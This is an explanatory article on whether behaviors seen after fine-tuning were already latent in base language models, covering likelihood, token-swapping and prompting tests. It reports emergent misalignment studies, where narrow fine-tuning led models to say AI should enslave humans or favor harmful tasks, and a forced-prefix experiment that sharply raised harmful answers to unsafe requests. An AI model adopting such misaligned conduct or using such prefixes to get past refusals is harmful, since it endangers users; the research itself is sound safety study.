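# Testing whether a fine-tuned behavior was already latent in the base model

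## What it means to say a behavior was latent

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they train a network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model, which writes a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives, such as the first half of a news story or the start of a worked calculation. Post-training is everything developers do to the network after that, and it turns the base model into a system that answers questions, declines some requests and works through mathematics problems at length.

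When a behavior appears only after post-training, researchers call it latent if the base model could already produce it and the training merely brought it out. Otherwise, the training created the behavior.

Post-training uses a few main methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses. This is called distillation when another, usually stronger, model wrote the examples. Preference optimization takes two responses to the same request and makes the preferred one more probable, and direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to do it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems, a program checks each answer, and training reinforces the attempts that passed. Developers often use these methods in sequence. The openly released OLMo 3.1 Instruct went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and its developers released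 the model from each stage, so outsiders can look for the stage at which a behavior appeared.

### Three behaviors in dispute

Much of the research is about gains in mathematical reasoning after RLVR. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical gain on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. The base model Olmo-3-7B gets 42% right on a single attempt, and the version trained with reinforcement learning gets 75%.

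Acting like a chat assistant is a second example of a latent behavior. A base model has no fixed role, but it can play one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how early researchers got a rudimentary assistant from a base model by giving it fourteen sample conversations to continue. Post-training makes the assistant role the default.

The strangest of the three is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful conduct that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a chosen set of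 questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 after the same fine-tuning. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it.

### Why the answer matters

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to do something dangerous and it fails. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can produce the same failing score. A little data and computing power may be enough to unlock a latent ability, so someone with modest resources could do it. Teaching an absent ability takes more information, and the resources required are easier to predict. The model's failure is therefore weak reassurance unless the evaluator has also tried to bring the behavior out.

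The persona selection account of Marks and colleagues at Anthropic also depends on whether the behavior was already latent in the base model. Pretraining text contains many speakers, real and fictional, human and machine, and a network that predicts their words well learns to simulate many characters. On this account, post-training picks one of them, "the Assistant", and refines it. To predict the effect of a training example, one should then ask what sort of character would respond that way. Someone who adds security holes to code unasked is probably malicious, or at least careless of others, so training on such code shifts the Assistant toward such characters. Someone who writes the same code on request is only following instructions. This matches the controls in the experiment by Betley and colleagues rather well.

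The persona account can explain more of a chat model's behavior if post-training adds less from scratch. Marks and colleagues say that how much it adds is very poorly understood, and they cite evidence on both sides. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data. In another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

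They also report a result that does not fit the account well. A user's message says that a coin flip will decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, and the text stops just before the outcome. The next word is part of the user's message, so the Assistant's preferences should not affect it. Yet in one example Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the side that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Its base model typically treated such coins as fair. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) found the same bias in most of the open post-trained models tested, in three families and at sizes up to 72 billion parameters, and little or none in their base models. The bias appeared at the DPO stage in OLMo 3.1 Instruct but never appeared in the parallel OLMo 3 Think models, which went through the same kinds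 of stages with different preference data.

The base model's near-zero reading on one style of prompt shows only that it has no such bias by default. Post-training appears to have added the bias, but a different prompt, such as one that sets up a story about a scrupulous machine, might bring it out in the base model too. It isn't obvious whether that would count as the same behavior.

### Why a nonzero probability is not enough

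The weakest claim of latency is that the base model gives the behavior some probability. This is nearly always true, so it is useless. A language model chooses each token through a softmax, a function that turns the network's scores into probabilities, and none of those probabilities is exactly zero as long as the scores are finite. Every finite response that the generation rules permit therefore has a positive probability, as *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes. These responses include a correct proof of any theorem short enough to write down, as well as the same proof with its symbols scrambled.

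The probability of one exact text is a poor measure of whether a behavior was latent, because even an ordinary answer can be extremely improbable. If each token of a 200-token answer had a probability of one half, the whole answer would have a probability of about 10^-60. A behavior therefore has to be defined as a class of responses. For each question, Wu and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the responses a checker would accept, and they count the question as accessible if the total exceeds a chosen threshold.

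A sensible threshold depends on how many attempts one can make. If a single response succeeds with probability s, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. For a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 responses, this probability is about 1% with 100 attempts, 63% with 10,000 and over 99% with 50,000.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines elicitation and creation relative to a model's accessible support, the set of behaviors it can produce in practice under stated limits on sampling, search and training. Elicitation is training that makes a behavior already in this set more frequent or reliable, and creation is training that adds a behavior from outside it. The training method alone does not show which has happened. SFT on a stronger model's solutions may pass on something the base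 model would never have produced, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model may only amplify behaviors that model could already produce.

Whether a behavior counts as latent therefore depends on the sampling budget. The same training run can count as creation with a budget of 100 samples and as elicitation with a budget of 50,000. This is a weakness of the definition, and Li and Liu offer no single procedure for estimating accessible support. Without a budget, however, every behavior would count as latent.

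They distinguish four regimes, according to where the target behavior lies in the base model's distribution:

- Demonstration-covered elicitation: the base model already produces the behavior under ordinary sampling, and the training examples cover it well. Training steadies it. Many cases of instruction following, formatting and style belong here, and SFT and reinforcement learning may then have much the same effect.
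- Tail reweighting: the behavior is rare in single attempts but turns up when one samples many times. Training can make it common, and the jump in benchmark scores is easy to mistake for creation.
- Barrier-crossing discovery: success depends on a series of individually unlikely or unstable steps, as in long reasoning or the use of several tools, and ordinary sampling does not reliably get to the end. Something has to change how the model generates its attempts, such as a search that keeps several partial solutions alive or a reward for useful intermediate steps.
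- Unsupported: the base model gives the behavior no probability at all, so SFT without examples of it has nothing to copy and reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. Progress needs new information, for example more data or stronger pretraining.

Taken literally, the unsupported regime is almost empty because, as Li and Liu note, softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. It makes more sense as a limiting case, covering responses that no realistic number of samples would produce. The distinction between tails and barriers is also less sharp than the list suggests, because a response that needs ten unlikely steps is also a very unlikely response, and would turn up with enough samples.

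### How reward training changes the odds

The case for tail reweighting rests on a short piece of mathematics. Reinforcement learning on language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then aims for the highest average reward R minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. Write p₀(y|x) for the base model's probability of response y to prompt x. The distribution that solves this problem exactly is

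q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. The new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(R/β). A small β means a weak penalty and a strong pull toward reward.

For two competing behaviors A and B, Z cancels, and the odds of A against B grow by a factor of exp((R_A − R_B)/β). If the base model produces A a thousand times less often than B, the two become equally likely when the reward gap divided by β reaches ln 1000, about 6.9. With a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, that happens at β ≈ 0.145. At β = 0.2 the factor is about 148, and A makes up only 13% of the responses that show either behavior. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and A's share is 96%. A modest change in the penalty can therefore make an occasional behavior nearly universal. Someone who saw only the model before and after fine-tuning might well conclude that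 it had acquired a new skill, even though fine-tuning had only rescaled the probabilities of behaviors it already produced.

Under the formula, a response that had zero probability in the original model still has zero probability after training. If the reward only distinguishes right from wrong, the formula raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so the mix of correct methods doesn't change. The formula also describes only the end point of training, which training may not reach because it can reward only the responses it samples. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) gives a bound showing that a rare correct answer cannot be both nearly certain after training and found with few samples from the original model.

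Real training runs also depart from the ideal. Under exact reweighting with a right-or-wrong reward, a question that the base model sometimes solves cannot become harder for the trained model. But Wu and colleagues found that RLVR models lost more solvable questions than they gained in every overall model comparison. The formula is best read as a description of what reweighting alone could achieve.

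### Four things that can be latent

People who disagree about whether "reasoning" or "misalignment" was latent are sometimes talking about different things. It helps to separate an ability, a tendency, the parts of a behavior, and the rule for when to use them.

An ability is what a model can do under favorable conditions, and a tendency is what it does without special help. Wang and colleagues separated the two by making Olmo-3-7B begin every response with the same two tokens, a period followed by a blank line and then "Okay", without changing its weights. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of the version trained with reinforcement learning. So for most of these problems, the base model had the ability and lacked only the tendency to start its response in a way that leads to a correct answer.

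However, a "base" model may have been trained on more than ordinary human text. Before its release as a base model, Olmo-3-7B went through a mid-training phase on selected data that included synthetic reasoning traces, 83% of which open with "Okay". The result shows how developed the ability was when reinforcement learning began, but not that ordinary human text would have been enough to produce it.

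For emergent misalignment, whether the behavior was latent is mainly a question of tendency. A base model trained on novels and web forums can write a villain's lines, but it may or may not have already been inclined to answer ordinary questions in that voice. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it too gave misaligned answers at a high rate. Because the fine-tuned model answered everything with code, they had to put the questions inside the code of a web application, and they warn that this setting blurs the line between insecure code and misaligned speech. The experiment shows that emergent misalignment does not require the chat post-training that commercial models receive, but it does not show how much of the tendency came from pretraining and how much from the fine-tuning examples.

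A model can have all the parts of a behavior without having the behavior itself. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small models on two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the string left by one place and adding three to the first digit (modulo ten). The models carried out each operation almost perfectly, but they solved none of 150 problems that mixed the two in sequences of two to four steps, even with 64 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning then left two of the three models at zero, because there were no correct solutions to reinforce. When Qu showed the models 100 worked examples of mixed sequences before reinforcement learning, one of those two, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 6% of the problems on a single attempt before reinforcement learning and 45% after it.

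So having the parts was not enough for training to assemble them, at least in this toy task. Whether to call the assembled skill latent is partly a choice of words, but the choice matters because an evaluator who tests only for complete solutions would have scored these models the same as models that had never seen the second operation.

Finally, a base model may be able to take the steps a behavior requires without taking them at the right times. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built hybrids in which a base model writes the text while a trained reasoning model determines when to steer it toward a particular kind of step, such as checking a result or backtracking. The hybrids recovered about 76% of the performance gap between the base and trained models for models trained with reinforcement learning, and 11% for distilled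 models. The researchers interpret this to mean that reinforcement learning mostly teaches when to use steps the base model can already take, whereas distillation teaches new ones.

The two-token experiment is in some tension with that account. If fixing the opening is enough to match reinforcement learning, with no guidance afterward, then much of the timing must also have been in the base model. The results don't contradict each other, because the two groups studied different models.

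### Finding a behavior and failing to find it

Finding one genuine instance of the behavior in the base model proves that the model can produce it within that sampling budget, but finding none only puts an upper limit on how common it can be. Wu and colleagues calculate this limit for independent samples. After zero successes in 8,192 attempts at a question, the success rate could still be as high as 0.037%, or about one in 2,700, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 366 successes, which is plenty for reinforcement learning to work with.

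Before reinforcement learning, the third model in Qu's experiment, Gemma-3-1B, failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems, as did the other two models. Afterward, it solved 48% of them on a single attempt, averaged over three runs. Qu checked the logs and found that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before training began. The skill was therefore just barely reachable before training, but the test did not include the problems on which it appeared.

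Testing the parts of a behavior in isolation can also miss an ability the model has. Some of Qu's models had seen the second operation only inside mixed sequences. They almost always failed when asked to perform it alone, but used it correctly within some complete solutions.

Positive results also need checking, because a model given enough samples will answer a multiple-choice question correctly by luck, and a prompt with worked examples may supply the behavior it is meant to reveal. Even a sound positive result shows only that the base model could produce the behavior, and training may have produced it in a different way. Venhoff and colleagues note that distilled and reinforcement-trained models of similar size reach similar benchmark scores, although steps drawn from the base model account for far less of the gain in the distilled models.

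## How probable the base model finds the trained model's outputs

One way to test whether a behavior was already latent is to take a response in which the trained model shows the behavior and measure how probable that response is under the base model. This takes very little compute, because a language model can assign a probability to each token of a response it did not write in a single pass through the network.

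The procedure is short:

1. Give the trained model a prompt and save its response.
2. Feed the prompt and the response to the base model, which reads them without generating anything.
3. At every position, record the probability that the base model gives to the token that actually comes next, and the rank of that token among all the tokens it could have chosen.
4. Summarize the record, for example as the share of tokens that the base model ranks first, or as an average.

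The base model assigns a probability to each token after reading the trained model's text up to that point. Most of these probabilities therefore show how well it can continue the trained model's response, and only a few show whether it would have started that response itself. Suppose the trained model opens with a word that the base model would almost never use, and everything after that word is predictable. The base model then assigns high probability to every token but the first, although it would almost never have produced the response by itself.

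### Token ranks in chat models

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used this procedure to find out what chat training changes. They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 instructions by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable token. Then they looked up the rank of each token in the base model and sorted the positions into three classes:

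- Unshifted: the chat model's token is also the base model's first choice. These were 77.7% of positions.
- Marginal: the token is the base model's second or third choice (14.5%).
- Shifted: the token ranks below third (7.8%).

Words that carried knowledge were mostly at unshifted positions. In one answer, the word "Chihuahua" and the figures for the dog's weight and length were all the base model's top predictions. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or words that begin a refusal or a caveat, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The two models also differed less later in a response. Two other pairs of 7B models, whose chat versions were trained with SFT only, gave similar results. Lin and colleagues concluded that chat training mainly teaches the style of an assistant and that the knowledge comes from pretraining. They then tested this by prompting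 base models.

The ranks support the claim about knowledge better than the claim about style. Rank is a crude measure because a second-ranked token can have a probability of nearly one half or one in a million, depending on how much probability the base model gives the top-ranked token. The marginal class therefore mixes real alternatives with tokens the base model would almost never produce.

Tokens that look stylistic can also determine whether a response is harmful. Wang and colleagues gave the base model Olmo-3-7B a set of unsafe requests and forced the start of its responses. When they forced a period, a blank line and then "Okay", 0.2% of the responses were harmful. When they kept the word and changed only the punctuation and spacing around it, 42.4% were harmful. A count of shifted tokens would differ by only one or two between the two cases.

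If the shifted tokens are all that a base model lacks, supplying them should be enough to make it behave like a chat model. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) tested this in *Nudging*. They first found that the base model tends to be uncertain at the shifted positions, which makes them fairly easy to locate. Its top token had a probability below one half at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the shifted ones. So they let a large base model write, and had a much smaller chat model supply the next word whenever the base model's confidence fell below a threshold. About 10% of the tokens came from the small model.

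On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the base model Llama-2-70B solved 10.0% when given only the instruction, and the 7B chat model solved 25.5%. Together they solved 46.2%, close to the 48.5% of the 70B chat model. Neither model scored that high alone, so the arithmetic must have come largely from the base model and the habit of working through it from the small chat model. The Gemma-2 result is harder to interpret because the small chat model already solved 63.8% alone, compared with 74.6% for the pair, so much of the ability may have come from the inserted words.

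### The perplexity test

For reasoning models, the best-known likelihood test is a small one by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. It uses perplexity, which condenses the token probabilities p₁, …, p_T of a response into one number:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p_t)

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. A response would have a perplexity of 2 if, for example, the model gave every token a probability of one half.

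Yue and colleagues drew two problems at random from AIME 2024, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition. For each problem, they collected 16 responses from the base model Qwen2.5-7B, 16 from a version trained with RLVR, and 8 from OpenAI's o1, then computed the perplexity of every response under the base model. The RL model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, meaning they were about as predictable to the base model as its own most typical responses. Yue and colleagues concluded from this result, and from a comparison of which problems each model can solve in many attempts, that the RL model's reasoning paths were all already present in the base model's distribution.

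Two problems are very few for a claim about all reasoning paths. But more problems would not cure the main weakness, which is that perplexity is an average. Take a response of 1,000 tokens in which the base model gives 960 tokens a probability of 0.95 and the other 40 a probability of 0.01. The average negative log-probability is

(960 × 0.0513 + 40 × 4.605) / 1,000 ≈ 0.233

and the perplexity is e^0.233, or about 1.26. A response in which every token had a probability of 0.79 would score the same. Yet the chance of sampling those 40 choices is 0.01^40, or 10^-80. If the solution depends on exactly those 40 tokens, the base model will never find it by sampling, and the low perplexity gives no hint of the problem.

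Common sampling settings can reduce the chance of sampling an improbable response to zero. Yue and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 95% and discards the rest. A token with a probability of 0.01 will often be discarded, and then the model cannot produce it. Reinforcement learning also often makes responses longer, which lowers their probability under the base model. At a fixed perplexity, doubling the length of a response squares its probability.

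The opposite mistake is to read 10^-80 as the probability of the behavior, when it is the probability of only one of the many responses that show the behavior. Suppose that at each of the 40 positions the base model has 99 equally good tokens to choose from, each with a probability of 0.01. It then picks an acceptable token 99% of the time at each position, and has a 67% chance of doing so at all 40, although the perplexity of the response is still 1.26.

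So a behavior can have the same perplexity whether the base model shows it in two responses out of three or would not show it in the lifetime of the universe. The difference depends on whether the improbable tokens matter to the behavior. No score computed on a finished response can determine that, so one has to change the tokens and check whether the behavior remains.

### Swapping tokens between the two models

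*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, reports swaps in both directions. The team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by different RLVR recipes, SimpleRL and the less restrictive DAPO. Given the same text, the base and trained models had nearly identical next-token probabilities at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions. Where the RL models differed from the base model, their most probable token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO. Lin and colleagues found a very similar pattern in chat models.

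The team then generated responses with the base model, using an RL model's tokens only where the two models' distributions diverged. With SimpleRL, changing an average of 38 tokens per response raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to 25%, matching the RL model. Placing about 29 base-model tokens in the RL model's responses lowered accuracy back to 8%. DAPO produced a much stronger model, and its gain took more tokens to transfer. Changing 280 tokens per response, or 7.8% of the tokens, raised accuracy from 8% to 44%. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps in both directions, so no single token was responsible.

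The base-model tokens that made the results worse mostly looked sensible, and a reader would often have called them equivalent to the ones they replaced. This makes it hard to estimate by eye how many alternatives would do equally well, because two words that are interchangeable to a reader may lead the model to different continuations.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, took this further by separating the first token from the later ones. Their main pair of models was Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with reinforcement learning and no SFT. They tested on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 responses per problem. At each step, both models predict the next token from the text so far. If their most probable tokens differ, the procedure uses the RL model's token. Otherwise, the base model samples as usual. The last column of the table shows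 how much of the RL model's single-attempt gain each condition recovers.

| Condition | Correct on a single attempt | Solved in at least one of 16 | Share of RL gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to open with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% | 35% |
| Base model, forced to open with "Alright, I" | 11.61% | 35.00% | 17% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 36.67% | 51% |
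| RL model's token at disagreements | 18.44% | 43.33% | 90.5% |
| RL model | 19.32% | 40.00% | 100% |

The RL model supplied about 4% of the tokens, or some 250 per response, and this recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval 77% to 109%). On the easier MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain in three pairs of models, one from the Llama family. With these few tokens added, responses averaged 6,217 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the base model alone and 6,504 for the RL model, so the base model wrote almost twice as much as it normally does.

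All of these responses began with "Alright", because the RL model nearly always starts that way. Forcing the base model to start with the word, with no other help, recovered 35% of the gain. That figure is somewhat uncertain, since adding the word "I" cut the recovery in half and the base model's accuracy varied by about two points between repeated runs. There is stronger evidence that the later tokens contribute. Borrowing them after the same opening added 5.2 percentage points, with an interval from 3.1 to 7.6.

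Most of the benefit of the later tokens depends on which token the RL model chooses. Little of it comes from stopping the base model from sampling at random where it is uncertain. The fourth condition in the table tested this by using the base model's own top token where the models disagreed, which added only 1.5 points to the effect of the opening, about the size of the variation between runs.

Wang and colleagues gained much more from forcing the opening than Zhang and colleagues did, and two forced tokens were enough to match reinforcement learning. When they compared the predictions of the base and trained models, the largest differences were at the first two positions. In Qwen3-14B, reinforcement learning had raised the probability of an effective opening from 0.04 to 0.58. Both groups tested on AIME 2024, so harder problems do not explain the disagreement. But Wang and colleagues used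 larger base models, allowed responses of up to 31,744 tokens rather than 8,192, and searched for the opening that worked best in each model instead of using the RL model's usual one. They found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, so the share of a gain that comes from the first words depends on the model.

### What the later tokens do

One AIME problem illustrates the effect of borrowing tokens. It asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation factors into two simpler ones, with 51 and 67 solutions. The pair (0, 0) solves both, so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117. The base model can factor the equation, but it never checked for the overlap and failed all 16 attempts. The RL model succeeded 15 times and the token-borrowing procedure 10 times.

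In one of those ten responses, the text had reached the wrong total of 118. The base model's top choice for the next token was the start of a new section heading, while the RL model's was "Wait". The base model wrote most of the text that followed, which checked whether the two cases overlapped, solved the two equations together, found (0, 0) and subtracted one.

Zhang and colleagues tried several rules for making the base model output "Wait" more often, and none improved its accuracy. Forcing "Wait" wherever the base model began a new heading after a formula lowered single-attempt accuracy from 10.00% to 4.48%. Inserting it whenever it appeared among the base model's top five candidates gave 6.25%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, although the RL model writes "Wait" nearly six times per response.

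Zhang and colleagues examined the borrowed tokens in 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Of the 9,099 changes to the text, 75% were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were opening or pausing words like "Alright" and "Wait".

Zhang and colleagues also found that where a change occurs is much easier to predict than what the change is. A classifier that used only features of the base model's predictions, chiefly its confidence, could pick out the 10% of positions where reinforcement learning had changed the probabilities most. Given a random position from this group and a random position from outside it, the classifier ranked them correctly about 97% to 98% of the time. But none of the rules they tried could then supply the right token.

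### Whether a rare but decisive choice was latent

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes the generous view that the base model "already knows the necessary reasoning paths" and only needs to choose the right branch at a few critical moments. On this view, reinforcement learning selects among things the base model can already do. One could equally say that choosing the right branch at those moments is the skill a long calculation requires, and that the base model lacks it.

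The right token was usually among the base model's top three, but this does not settle the matter in favor of the generous view. Picking one of three tokens at each of 40 points allows 3^40 different responses, or about 12 billion billion. A mathematician could get good solutions out of a base model by steering it this way, and few people would say that the mathematics came from the base model.

A better test of latency is how much one must know about the problem to choose the words given to the base model. Choosing a forced opening takes almost no knowledge, because the same word starts every response and so can't carry any information about the solution. Any ability the base model gains from it was therefore latent in a strong sense.

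This holds even when the opening is extremely improbable. In one data-editing experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the mid-training data of Olmo-3-7B and retrained the model. The probability of "Okay" after a period and a blank line fell from 0.15 to about 5 × 10^-7. When they supplied "Okay" themselves, the model still reasoned as before, though it had already responded to this cue before mid-training. Without supplying the word, they would have missed this behavior with almost any number of samples.

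The later tokens, however, depend on the problem and on what the response has derived so far. In these experiments, only the RL model, a network of the same size that runs at every step, is known to choose them well. The procedure therefore can't distinguish a base model that needs a few hints from one that a more able model is steering. The example of the integer pairs suggests that the base model could already carry out many of the steps, including the check for overlap, but didn't reliably use them. Venhoff and colleagues similarly distinguished being able to carry out a step from using it at the right time. By Li and Liu's definition, the later choices count as latent only if some practical search or prompt can find them without the RL model. If a very simple correction were enough, as *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* reports for its own method, which doesn't use reinforcement learning,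 the case for calling the later choices latent would be much stronger.

It is also unclear whether the borrowed tokens let the base model solve problems it could not solve before. With 256 attempts per problem, the token-borrowing procedure of Zhang and colleagues solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the RL model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance, with an interval from −0.3 to 10.7 points. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish that reinforcement learning creates reasoning paths the base model lacked.

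### A coin that should be fair

The coin-flip test by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoids several of these difficulties. A user's message breaks off just before the result of the flip, and the test compares the probability of the next token in both models. Neither model wrote the preceding text. Since the only possible answers are "heads" and "tails", one can add up the probabilities of the different spellings of each and compare the totals, without multiplying probabilities over a long chain of tokens or accounting for a large family of equivalent responses.

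Nguyen built 400 such messages from ten harmless and ten harmful tasks, with each pair in four arrangements so that any bias toward the word "heads" or the task mentioned first would cancel out. The score is the probability of the side that leads to the harmless task minus the probability of the other side. It is 0 for a fair coin and 1 for a model that always predicts the harmless task. Nearly all the base models scored close to 0. After post-training, Qwen 2.5 14B scored 0.66, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.58 and Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.08, while Gemma 3 4B slightly favored the harmful side.

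The bias seems to reflect the assistant's own preferences. Nguyen separately asked six of the post-trained models which task in each pair they would rather perform. The harmful tasks they rejected most firmly also tended to bias the coin flip most, with a correlation of 0.62 across the six models.

The result shows that the other methods in this section can miss a behavior that post-training added. A base model that treats the coin as fair gives "heads" and "tails" about equal probability, so whichever one the trained model produces will be among the base model's top choices. Under Lin and colleagues' scheme, the position would count as unshifted or marginal, and the perplexity would be unremarkable. Post-training added a dependence between the answer and the tasks, which shows up only across many prompts. If a model chose the harmless side in all 400 messages, each answer would look ordinary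 on its own, but a fair coin would produce the full set only about once in 10^120 tries.

Nguyen also used the coin to test models with emergent misalignment. These were post-trained models with publicly available fine-tunings on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice, all of which are known to cause broad misconduct. The fine-tuning data contained ordinary user requests and nothing about coins. In the Qwen models, the bias toward the harmless task shrank but remained positive, as one would expect if the fine-tuning had only undone some of the earlier chat training. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell to about zero with medical advice, −0.14 with extreme sports and −0.17 with financial advice. The base models score near zero, so undoing the chat training could not by itself have produced the two negative scores. Those two fine-tunings pushed the model toward the harmful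 task, which the base model does not favor by default.

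## Reproducing the behavior in the base model with a prompt

A prompting test has the base model write its own answers, instead of scoring text that the trained model wrote, as a likelihood test does. The experimenter puts a few worked examples or a description of the character who is answering, usually, before each question, then compares the base model's answers with the trained model's answers to the same questions. If the base model now behaves like the trained one, the behavior did not require any change to the weights.

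Reproducing the behavior with a prompt is more direct evidence that it was latent than a low perplexity is, because the base model has to produce the text itself instead of scoring each token after text that the trained model wrote. But somebody wrote the examples in the prompt, often in imitation of a trained model. Language models can learn from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, so a prompt can teach the base model a behavior as well as bring out one it already had.

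### Three examples and a set of rules

The best-known experiment of this kind followed from the token-rank analysis of Lin and colleagues, which suggested that chat training mostly changes style. They wrote a fixed 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, that contains rules for a helpful and harmless assistant and three questions with sample answers. The questions are about renewable energy, a detective interrogating a suspect, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers open warmly, list their points and end with a friendly summary. The third also objects to torture and offers constructive suggestions.

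Lin and colleagues gave the URIAL prompt to three base models and had OpenAI's models score the responses to 1,000 instructions on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare question template, 3.18 with plainly written examples, and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the 4.47 of its chat version. With URIAL, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B scored slightly higher than their tuned versions, 4.63 to 4.44 and 4.74 to 4.67.

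In 2023 this looked like strong evidence that an assistant's manner was latent. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues then tried the same prompt on more base models (*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, 2024). They used MT-Bench, an established test in which a model answers a question and a follow-up, and its answers are scored from 1 to 10. The table shows six of their nine pairs.

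| Model family | First answer: base with URIAL | First answer: tuned | Follow-up: base with URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

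Averaged over both questions, the tuned model scored higher in all nine pairs. The prompted base model gave better first answers in only two, both of which Lin and colleagues had already tested. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the first-answer score of the 70B base model with URIAL hardly improved, while the tuned version's rose from 7.37 to 8.96. Part of the original result therefore seems to reflect how modest the tuned models of 2023 were, and matching a weak chat model does not show that everything a good one does was latent in the base model.

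Some of the remaining gap came from the prompt. URIAL's examples are single exchanges, and when Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The decoding settings mattered too. With no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers when it always took the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The tuned model did well under almost any settings. If a base model rambles when sampled at random, less random decoding may therefore help more than adding examples.

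Adding more high-quality examples improved first answers only up to 10 to 30 examples, even though Llama-3.1-8B had room for more than 200. Choosing examples by their effect on the score worked better. With three such examples added to URIAL, Llama-3.1-8B reached 7.81, still below the tuned model's 8.27.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the base models on the same kind of examples. For first answers, prompting and fine-tuning worked about equally well on Mistral-7B-v0.2 with up to 50 examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting worked better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompt. Although all the examples were single exchanges, fine-tuning on more of them kept improving answers to follow-up questions. Adding more to the prompt made those answers worse, apparently because the model copied the examples' format too closely. So a prompt can fail to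 fully reproduce behavior that a little training would bring out.

Later results are also mixed. *RIDE* (2025) reports that base Mistral-7B-v0.1 prompted with restyled examples beat its tuned version on three datasets, but URIAL had already come close with this pair of models. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested models adapted to Basque. The base model averaged 2.98 without examples and 3.99 with URIAL, while the tuned model averaged 4.57, so the prompt closed a little under two thirds of the gap.

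### Misconduct from examples in a prompt

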